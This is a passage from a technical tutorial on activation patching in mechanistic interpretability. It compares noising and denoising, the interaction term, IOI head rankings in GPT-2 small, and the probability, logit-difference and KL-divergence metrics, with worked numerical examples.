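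- for noise, its amplitude as a number, the way the analyst measured the standard deviation, and the number of draws per prompt
- results at several amplitudes, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends, and under replacement for at least those prompts that have a suitable partner
- the number of prompts the analyst discarded because the lengths didn't match or the corruption didn't work.

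## Choosing the direction of patching

After choosing the two prompts, the analyst has to decide which run to overwrite. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the clean behaviour returns. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. The Eiffel Tower experiment used denoising.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising are not mirror images and can give very different results. *reward-lens* uses noising by default and calls denoising "the symmetric choice", but it recommends noising for finding components that must stay intact and denoising for finding components that can flip the outcome on their own.

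### Four runs and an interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the difference using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the intermediate variable is the patched component, $M$. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, $M(a)$ the component's activation on the clean prompt, and $Y$ the metric, such as the logit difference. Two prompts and one component allow four runs:

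| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | $Y(a)$ |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean | $Y(a', M(a))$ |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | $Y(a')$ |

Denoising compares the last two rows and gives the pure indirect effect (PIE). Noising compares the first two and gives the natural indirect effect (NIE):

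$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \qquad\qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves a combination of all four runs, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the interaction (INT):

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT for any model and metric. The interaction (INT) is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

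Suppose again that the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that restoring one component raises it from −3 to 1. PIE is then 4. If corrupting the same component in the clean run only lowers the logit difference from 5 to 4, NIE is 1 and INT is −3. Dividing PIE and NIE by the 8-point gap between the two runs gives the component a score of 0.5 by denoising and 0.125 by noising, and both measurements are correct.

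Interactions arise because the residual stream carries information past every component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output. If later layers simply added the two contributions, INT would be zero.

The name of an effect can mislead readers about the direction of patching, so they should check which run the experimenter overwrote. Judea Pearl defined the natural indirect effect in 2001, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the same quantity the pure indirect effect. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* ranks heads by an "average indirect effect" that it computes from a sufficiency score, and denoising is the direction that tests sufficiency.

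### Redundant parts and parts that need each other

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between the two directions. Suppose components A and B feed a binary output, and both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

If the output needs only one of A and B (an OR gate), turning A on in the corrupted run changes the output from 0 to 1. Turning A off in the clean run does nothing, because B is still on. If the output needs both (an AND gate), turning A on in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still off, while turning A off in the clean run changes the output from 1 to 0. The table also shows components whose contributions are additive.

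| Relation | Output with neither, one or both on | Denoising A (PIE) | Noising A (NIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds AND and OR gates into a one-layer transformer with two heads. If $x$ is the number of active heads, $\max(0, x-1)$ gives AND and $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ gives OR, so ReLU, a very common nonlinearity, is enough to produce either. The paper then tests three automated circuit-finding methods on these gates. With noising, all three found both heads of the AND gate, but two found only one head of the OR gate and the third found neither. Which head those two found depended on the search order or the optimization's starting values. With denoising, the results for AND and OR were reversed.

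Epidemiologists call the AND pattern mediated interaction. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) illustrates it with clownfish, which are all born male. In a group of males, one fish becomes female, and she needs one of the remaining males to produce offspring. Here the group is the cause, the female is the intermediate variable, and offspring are the outcome. Adding a female without males has no effect, so PIE is 0. Removing the female from a group with males prevents all offspring, so NIE is 1.

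Whether patching finds a component also depends on the component's place in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any one of them breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone repairs the behaviour, because the neuron's clean value already reflects everything upstream. Restoring only the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising can therefore find every component in a chain where denoising tends to find only a cross-section of the circuit.

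Meng and colleagues located factual recall by denoising, so their results identify places from which GPT-2 XL can recover a fact. Testing whether those places are necessary would require a separate noising experiment, which could identify different ones. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, found that ablating a head did the most damage in layer 0, whereas restoring a head helped most in a different layer.

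### How far the rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in both directions on several tasks and compared the two rankings of the heads using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Change made to the clean prompt | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
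| IOI | The names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater than | The last two digits of the year become "01" | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | ABC corruption | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | ABC corruption | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater than | The last two digits of the year become "01" | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The lowest values probably exaggerate the practical problem. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, most of which presumably do little for IOI, and Spearman's correlation gives as much weight to rank changes among negligible heads as among important ones. Comparing the heads that an analyst would report is more useful, and this is possible with the data for GPT-2 small.

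Why do the two directions nearly agree on some tasks? Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream $z$ at that point into the metric. Then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

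The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs. If $\Psi$ has no curvature there, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. If the prompts produce similar activations, both distances are small and so is their product. Halving both distances reduces the bound to at most a quarter of its original value. In six IOI heads, the researchers gradually moved the patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

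An analyst can't reliably judge this closeness by reading the prompts, because a small edit to the text can change activations a lot. The "greater than" prompts differ by only two digits and the gender-bias prompts by a pronoun, yet their rankings agree much less than those for IOI with swapped names. Even when the bound keeps the interaction tiny, the interaction can still reorder heads with nearly equal effects. For both reasons, it is safer to run patching in both directions.

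Testing on artificial models may not reveal this problem. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers models with known circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such models and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. A method that relies on one direction could therefore do well on these models and still miss components in a trained model.

### What each direction misses in the IOI circuit

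The researchers measured both effects in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts with ABC corruption. The table lists seven of the circuit's 26 heads, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write head names in the form L9H9 instead of 9.9.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
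| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but the interaction cancels almost all of it under noising. Head 9.6, another Name Mover, even has a negative noising effect. Corrupting it makes the model slightly better at the task, so an analyst who used only noising would probably call the head harmful.

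Wang and colleagues also used noising to find both heads, but they applied path patching directly to the logits, so the change couldn't affect other heads. That probably explains why the Name Movers stood out.

Noising also gives lower ranks to the four Backup Name Mover Heads that behave most like Name Movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Denoising misses heads that prepare information for other heads. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, does by PIE.

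Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 rank in the top 26 by NIE and 14 by PIE, but only ten are in both lists. The three missing from both are the two Negative Name Movers and backup head 11.2. They lower the score of the right answer, so a ranking from most helpful to most harmful puts them at the bottom. Ranking heads by absolute effect would find them in either patching direction.

These blind spots also depend on the corrupted prompt. With ABC prompts, the Name Movers have only unrelated names to copy, so denoising misses the heads that influence which name they copy. Zhang and Nanda did detect heads 5.5 and 8.6 by denoising when the corrupted prompt kept both candidate names.

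Noising can miss the same heads under a different corruption. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of using ABC prompts, all four Induction Heads dropped out of the top 26 by NIE, including 5.5, which had ranked second. Wang and colleagues found that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name, and that patching in a different name at the same position hardly changes the logit difference. This may explain the drop, because swapping two names throughout a sentence leaves the repetition in the same positions, so these heads would send much the same signal in both runs.

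### Backup heads and other forms of redundancy

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects the OR problem to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and each throw alone would break it. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle would still have broken with either one removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would break the bottle only if hers were missing.

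Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so ablating any one of them shows that it contributes.

The compensation can be strong. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their usual outputs, so that they couldn't respond, lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

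Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures the effect of removing each head in the intact model and again after a chosen set of heads has been removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. With the Name Movers as the chosen set, a randomly picked backup outranked a randomly picked other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. With other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94.1% figure fell to about 40%.

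That test favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their effect on the logits after removing the Name Movers. An analyst must also know beforehand which heads to remove, so the method can complete a partly known circuit but can't find one from scratch.

The pairwise measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues are evidence against reading a negative interaction as a sign of a backup. Three of the four backups that behave most like Name Movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had about the same noising effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. The effects of other heads rose clearly when the Name Movers were not working, from 0.05 to 0.31 for 10.2 and from −0.36 to 0.24 for 11.2.

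The largest reported change was in Negative Name Mover 10.7, which is not a backup head. It went from −1.25 to 0.27, which means it stopped suppressing the right answer when there was no Name Mover output to counteract. Noising therefore probably hides the Name Movers' effect partly because this suppression stops, and not only because backup heads take over.

Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about backup components, because an earlier study found that they make up for only about 70% of a lost component's effect, so the effect can still be detected. It isn't safe to assume this for individual heads. Noising head 9.9 has only 11% of the effect of denoising it, and noising head 9.6 has an effect with the wrong sign.

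Redundancy also occurs outside attention heads. On the "greater than" task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the MLPs of GPT-2 small and measured the drop in the model's preference for valid years. Ablating MLP 1 reduced the preference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### One importance score or two

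Many uses of patching require a single number for each component. Automated methods rank components and keep those above a cutoff, and engineers who want to simplify a model must decide which parts to keep. *HydraHead* (2026), a study of how to combine different kinds of attention in one model, treats a component as indispensable if noising it causes a large drop and as dispensable if the drop is negligible. This test is reasonable for changing one head at a time but risky for changing many, because two heads in an OR relation would both look dispensable, and the model could fail if both were removed.

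Denoising estimates the pure indirect effect (PIE), which excludes the interaction. Despite its name, PIE isn't a cleaner score, because excluding the interaction also removes nearly all evidence of the Induction and Duplicate Token Heads, which contribute only in combination with other parts.

Chen and colleagues combine the directions by adding the noising and denoising objectives. In GPT-2 small, removing the resulting circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of equal size found by noising alone. The circuits from the combined objective also varied less between random seeds, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did. Averaging the two effects would also detect both kinds of head, giving 1.43 for head 9.9 and 0.55 for head 5.5. But a combined score can't show whether a component is redundant or depends on others, so Chen and colleagues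 compare the separate results to find out. In the IOI task, connections found only by noising tended to come from heads with different functions, while those found only by denoising tended to come from heads with the same function.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise treating the interaction as a diagnostic, following Ikram and VanderWeele, who argue that it can reveal real biological processes and isn't just a nuisance. The IOI results partly support this advice. The interaction was negative for all three Name Movers and positive for all the S-Inhibition, Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads, so its sign carries information about function. But the researchers could check this only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that interactions would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread across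 many components.

The sign of an interaction is also ambiguous. Induction Heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions, yet they relate to the S-Inhibition Heads in opposite ways. Ablating an S-Inhibition Head makes an Induction Head matter less, as in an AND gate, but it also makes a Negative Name Mover less harmful. A large interaction shows that a component's effect depends on something else in the model, but only further experiments on pairs or groups of components can identify what it depends on.

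The interaction is most useful as a warning that a single score is incomplete. Computing it adds little computation, because both directions use the same clean and corrupted runs and only the number of patched runs doubles. When NIE and PIE nearly agree, one importance score is enough for that task and corruption. When they differ, a paper should report both, and should rank components by noising if the question is what the model needs, or by denoising if it is what can restore the behaviour. Papers should also report the spread across prompts alongside the averages, because for 22 of the 26 IOI heads the standard deviation of PIE was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

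## Choosing the metric

The noising and denoising effects both depend on the metric $Y$, which turns the model's logits for its whole vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2) into one number. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, this was the choice that changed conclusions most. Zhang and Nanda compare the three common metrics:

- **Probability** is $P(r)$, the probability that the model gives to the right answer $r$.
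- **Logit difference** is $\text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r')$, where $r'$ is a wrong answer that the analyst names.
- **KL divergence** measures how far the output distribution $P$ is from that of the clean run, over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, so a helpful patch lowers it. The patching effect is the size of that drop.

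### A worked example

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", and the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted run, patch A lowers the logit of "John" by 2, and patch B raises the logits of both names by 2.

| Run | Logits (Mary, John, the) | P(Mary) | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5, 2, 3 | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 2, 3, 4 | 0.09 | −1 | 1.61 |
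| Patch A | 2, 1, 4 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Patch B | 4, 5, 4 | 0.21 | −1 | 0.99 |

In the corrupted run, for example, $e^2 + e^3 + e^4 \approx 82.1$, so the probability of "Mary" is $e^2/82.1 \approx 0.09$. "John" gets 0.24 and "the" gets 0.67. The clean probabilities are 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, which gives

$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.84 \ln\frac{0.84}{0.09} + 0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.24} + 0.11 \ln\frac{0.11}{0.67} \approx 1.61$$

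Dividing each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts the metrics on one scale:

| Patch | Effect by probability | Effect by logit difference | Effect by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.16 | 0 | 0.39 |

Patch A recovers half the behaviour and patch B recovers none when measured by logit difference, but patch B has the larger effect on the other two metrics. All six numbers are correct. Patch A changes which name the model ranks higher, while patch B makes the model more likely to output a name at all. The analyst has to decide which of these effects the study is about.

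### Negative heads and the floor effect

Restoring a Negative Name Mover Head in a corrupted run should make "Mary" less likely. But when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", the probability of the original answer, "Mary", already averaged only 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average.

The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. Under the two-standard-deviation rule, a harmful head is detected only if its effect is below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Because the floor is −0.030, the detectable range is only 0.003 wide. Head 10.7 fell within that range and was detected. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and was missed, even though it removed roughly three quarters of the remaining probability. Both heads were detected with logit difference, which has no floor.

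ABC corruption leaves "Mary" almost no probability. Zhang and Nanda found both negative heads under this corruption when they measured logit difference, but neither when they measured probability. Noise on the second "John" leaves "Mary" a probability of 0.13, which can fall far enough to reveal both heads. So when probability detects head 11.10 under noise but not under replacement, the head needn't be behaving differently. The disagreement can be explained by the fact that a probability already near zero can't fall much further.

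The floor mainly affects denoising, because noising starts from the higher clean probability. Noising has a ceiling instead. If the probability of the right answer is already close to 1, corrupting a harmful head can hardly raise it further.

Dividing by the corrupted probability doesn't solve the problem either. Stolfo and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic using a metric that includes the relative change in the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the metric's very sharp peak under token replacement and traced it to the denominator, which was usually tiny and so magnified every difference between layers.

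Some studies still use probability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, uses it to find attention heads that help a model infer a relation, such as "opposite of", from examples in the prompt. The floor matters little in that study because it looks for heads that push towards the right answer. It matters more in a search for everything that affects a behaviour.

### Factual recall and the last subject token

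Probability can distort helpful effects too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01 and the other logits stay fixed. Raising its logit by 1 adds 1.7 percentage points, while raising it by 3 adds 15.9. The second effect is three times as large as the first in logits but about nine times as large in probability, so a heatmap of probabilities will look sharper.

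The choice of metric is relevant to Meng and colleagues' claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last subject token, because they measured effects by probability. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at each token position, five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
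|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and probability, the combination that Meng and colleagues used, the last subject token has a clearly larger effect than the middle ones. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger effect. With replacement, the last token has the larger effect under both metrics, but switching from probability to logit difference shrinks its lead from more than fourfold to about a fifth. Zhang and Nanda saw the same shift with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

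The last subject token still matters under logit difference, but it becomes doubtful that it matters much more than the rest of the name. An analyst who had started with that metric would probably have written that recall draws on the whole subject, and might not have singled out one token for further study.

The ratios are an imperfect test of the original claim, which was about middle layers, because they also include the first few layers. Zhang and Nanda attribute the large effects at the last subject token in those early layers to the first MLP, which strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. Ratios for the middle layers alone would be more informative.

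Some evidence suggests that where the effects appear also depends on the subject's length. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced 100 sentences with single-token subjects and found larger effects at the word right after the subject in all the models it tested. The study suggests that the model builds up information across the tokens of a longer name and consolidates it at the last one, but does part of this at the next word when the name is a single token.

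Comparing peak heights between models is similarly risky, because a model that assigns its answers higher probability has more probability to lose and regain. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* accounted for this by comparing models on facts with similar clean probabilities.

### What logit difference cancels

A head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, consider this a major advantage of the metric, because such a head helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between the two. Patch B in the worked example behaves like this head.

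Logit difference also suits transformers because the logits are a nearly linear function of the residual stream (a normalization step makes the relation inexact). A component that always adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" therefore scores 1 before dividing by the gap, whatever the other components do. If the metric were probability, the component's score would depend on what the logit difference was before it added 1.

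The cancellation only works if the two sides have equal weight. For the "greater than" task, Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all the valid years and subtracted the summed logits of the years that were too small. After "1745", there are 54 larger two-digit endings and 45 smaller ones, so a head that raised every ending's logit by 1 would raise this metric by 9. Using averages instead of sums would have cancelled that effect exactly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* subtracts the mean logit of the nine other confidence levels from the logit of the original level.

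*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models distinguish living from non-living things. Its metric is the average logit of a set of animate words minus that of a set of inanimate words. The researchers compared this with an average over only the highest-scoring words in each set and with a difference in average probabilities. They chose the full logit average because it was stable across models and avoided the "numerical compression" of the probabilities.

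### What logit difference leaves out

The score depends on which wrong answer the analyst picks. "Mary" minus "John" is an obvious choice for IOI, but when the right answer is "Paris", subtracting "Rome" could highlight different components than subtracting "London". There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for patching. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) offers a rough guide from a related method, which traces a logit difference back to the tokens that contributed to it. It tested three other pairs of right and wrong tokens in 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. That is fairly stable, but changing a quarter of the top ten components would be enough to change a circuit diagram.

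Analysts must also choose how to score answers longer than one token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses only the first token of multi-token country names. Using only the first token fails when the right and wrong answers begin with the same token, as two long numbers often do, because their logit difference is then always zero. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, instead sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and compares the totals.

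A more serious weakness is that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. The corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that flattens its output shrinks that answer's lead. In the worked example, a patch that made all three logits equal would raise the difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.25, despite destroying everything the model computed. The bias is larger when each prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted, as in Zhang and Nanda's factual pairs. The average logit differences of the two runs are then exact opposites, so a flat output scores 0.5.

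Patch A is a milder case. It scores 0.50 without raising the logit of "Mary", and after the patch the model gives "the" a probability of 0.84. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers to catch such false positives.

*Test, then Route* (2026) builds a similar check into its metrics. The study patches models that must answer "A" or "B" according to a rule in the prompt. It reports the usual recovery in logit difference and how often a patch flips the answer, counting a flip only if "A" and "B" keep a combined probability of at least 0.30. With the same threshold for "Mary" and "John", patch A would not count as a flip, because it makes the model prefer "Mary" but leaves the two names with a combined probability of only 0.16.

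### When KL divergence works better

KL divergence doesn't require the analyst to specify a wrong answer, so it can be applied to any next-token prediction. It also reflects changes across the whole output distribution, which suits it to analyses that aim to reproduce everything the model does on a prompt.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) call KL divergence the "least flawed" metric they tried in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm starts with the full model, tests each connection, and removes it if doing so worsens the metric by less than a set threshold. If the metric is logit difference, the algorithm can remove every connection that lowers it. On IOI, it could produce circuits with a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. KL divergence penalizes such circuits because their output no longer resembles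 the full model's.

Conmy and colleagues tested the metrics by checking how well the algorithm recovered the connections in published circuits, using a score that is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. On IOI, the algorithm scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. On "greater than", it scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with a difference in probabilities. The two metrics were nearly tied on Python docstrings. But a different method, which ranks components by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, did slightly better on IOI with logit difference (0.836) than with KL divergence (0.789). KL divergence's advantage may therefore come largely from how the search algorithm treats negative effects.

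That would also explain why Conmy and colleagues never found the Negative Name Movers when they maximized logit difference, although Zhang and Nanda found them easily with the same metric. Zhang and Nanda looked for large effects in either direction, while Conmy and colleagues' algorithm discards any connection whose removal improves the score.

KL divergence doesn't reliably detect negative heads either. Conmy and colleagues found these heads with it only at a low threshold, along with many heads that no earlier study had reported. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, KL divergence missed both negative heads, while logit difference detected them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that a circuit found with KL divergence may perform well but lack important heads that work against the task.

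Some studies measure KL divergence from the corrupted output instead of the clean one, which shows how far a patch moved the output but not whether it moved towards the clean behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) corrects this by subtracting the distance to the clean output from the distance to the corrupted one. In its experiments on refusal, the corrected metric gave much the same results as logit difference, so the paper kept logit difference as its main metric.

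*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that a KL-based measure became unstable after reinforcement learning made a model's answers almost deterministic. When nearly all the probability is on one token, a large KL value may partly reflect that concentration rather than the effect under study.

### Using several metrics together

If several metrics pick out the same components, the choice between them matters less. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of similarity between internal vectors and found nearly the same important heads and neurons with both. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest internal measures for narrower questions, such as how much a Name Mover head attends to the right name. They are more cautious about accuracy, which can miss a component that contributes without changing the top answer. Accuracy is better suited to confirming a complete circuit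 than to finding its parts.

For IOI and other tasks with a clear wrong answer, logit difference is the best main metric for single patches. The analyst should also save the logits of both answers, the probability of the right answer and the KL divergence from the same runs, because disagreements between the metrics help explain what the patch did. If logit difference rises while both answers lose probability, the patch may have damaged the model. If probability and KL divergence improve but logit difference doesn't, the component probably supports something more general than the choice between the two answers, such as predicting that a name comes next.

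## Choosing what to patch: token positions, layer windows and subspaces

The analyst must also decide how much of the model each patch overwrites. A patch can cover one token position or all of them, one layer or several neighbouring ones, and a component's whole activation or a single direction inside it. Larger patches usually have larger effects but localize less precisely. Subspaces are an exception, because patching part of a component can have a larger effect than patching all of it.

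### One position or all of them

In their IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda patched each attention head at all positions at once. This finds the heads that matter but doesn't show at which positions they matter. For the Python docstring task, they patched each head at each position separately. With token replacement and logit difference, heads 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5 mattered at the argument name that the model has to copy, while 2.3, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.6 mattered at the last token. This suggests that early heads process the name at its own position and later heads move it to the last token.

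Summing effects over positions can also hide some of them, because a component may help at one token and hurt at another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used a fast approximation of patching to score every connection at every position in five models. Summing these scores over positions cancelled 7–13% of the total. The loss is modest on average, but individual connections could lose much more.

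Patching by position requires positions that correspond across prompts. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) handle prompts of varying length by defining spans of tokens that play the same role in each example and scoring connections separately for each span. Their circuits gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness to the full model than circuits that treat all positions alike.

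Patching the residual stream at all positions can't show which layer matters, because the patching effect is exactly 1 at every layer. Later layers get all their information about the prompt from the residual stream, so replacing all of it at any one layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a site a complete cut. A single position is only a partial cut, since later layers still receive information from the other positions. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching all positions at that layer.

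Some studies patch a short run of tokens as a compromise. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that process images and text, patches a window around the answer because its two prompts can differ in length. Eight-token windows gave the layer curves that agreed best with a consensus across local windows. Larger windows sometimes gave smoother curves, which the study attributes to over-patching rather than better localization. Smoothness is poor evidence that a curve is right, but agreement with local windows is also a biased test, because it favours short windows over full-sequence patching.

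### Windows of adjacent layers

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time because single layers had almost no effect. To test what such a window adds, Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separately at the last subject token and summed the effects of neighbouring layers. For a five-layer window centred on layer 4, for example, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect of patching a whole window at once.

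With Gaussian noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the original setting, patching a window of layers jointly gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times those from summing single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda don't say which ratio belongs to which window, but they list the windows as 3, 5 and 10 layers, so the ratios presumably follow that order. If so, the ratio doesn't rise steadily with window size. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

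Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes for the excess:

- **Blocked corruption.** After a patch at layer 15 alone, the MLP in layer 16 still reads a residual stream that contains corrupted information, and it may write more of that information back. A window that includes layer 16 fixes its output at the clean value and prevents this.
- **Joint computation.** Several layers may together do something that none can do alone, such as giving the right answer's logit a major boost.

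There is evidence from another model that corrupted surroundings can mask a component's effect. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, found that restoring a single attention head in a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect. It therefore restored the residual stream from the layer below along with the head, and reported the effect of restoring that stream alone as a baseline. To separate the two causes in GPT-2 XL, an analyst could restore one MLP layer and replace its neighbours' outputs with their averages over many prompts. This would block the corrupted information without supplying the clean computation.

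The metric probably contributes too. When the right answer starts at a probability near zero, each equal increase in its logit adds more probability than the last. Three layers that each raise the logit by 1 can therefore have a joint effect about three times the sum of their separate effects, even if the layers don't affect each other. The metric can't be the full explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects across metrics and corruption methods.

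A windowed result therefore supports a claim about the window as a whole, such as "restoring layers 13 to 22 recovers this much". It doesn't show that the middle layer matters most or that every layer in the window contributes. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, which patches windows of two and four layers, adds that a large joint effect is not evidence that all the layers perform the same operation.

Windows can mislead even when the effects of individual layers add up. Suppose only layers 3, 7 and 8 matter in a nine-layer model. The table shows the effect an analyst would plot at each layer, in percentage points. Windows at either end are shorter because there are no more layers to include.

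| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched alone | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Window of three | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Window of five | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

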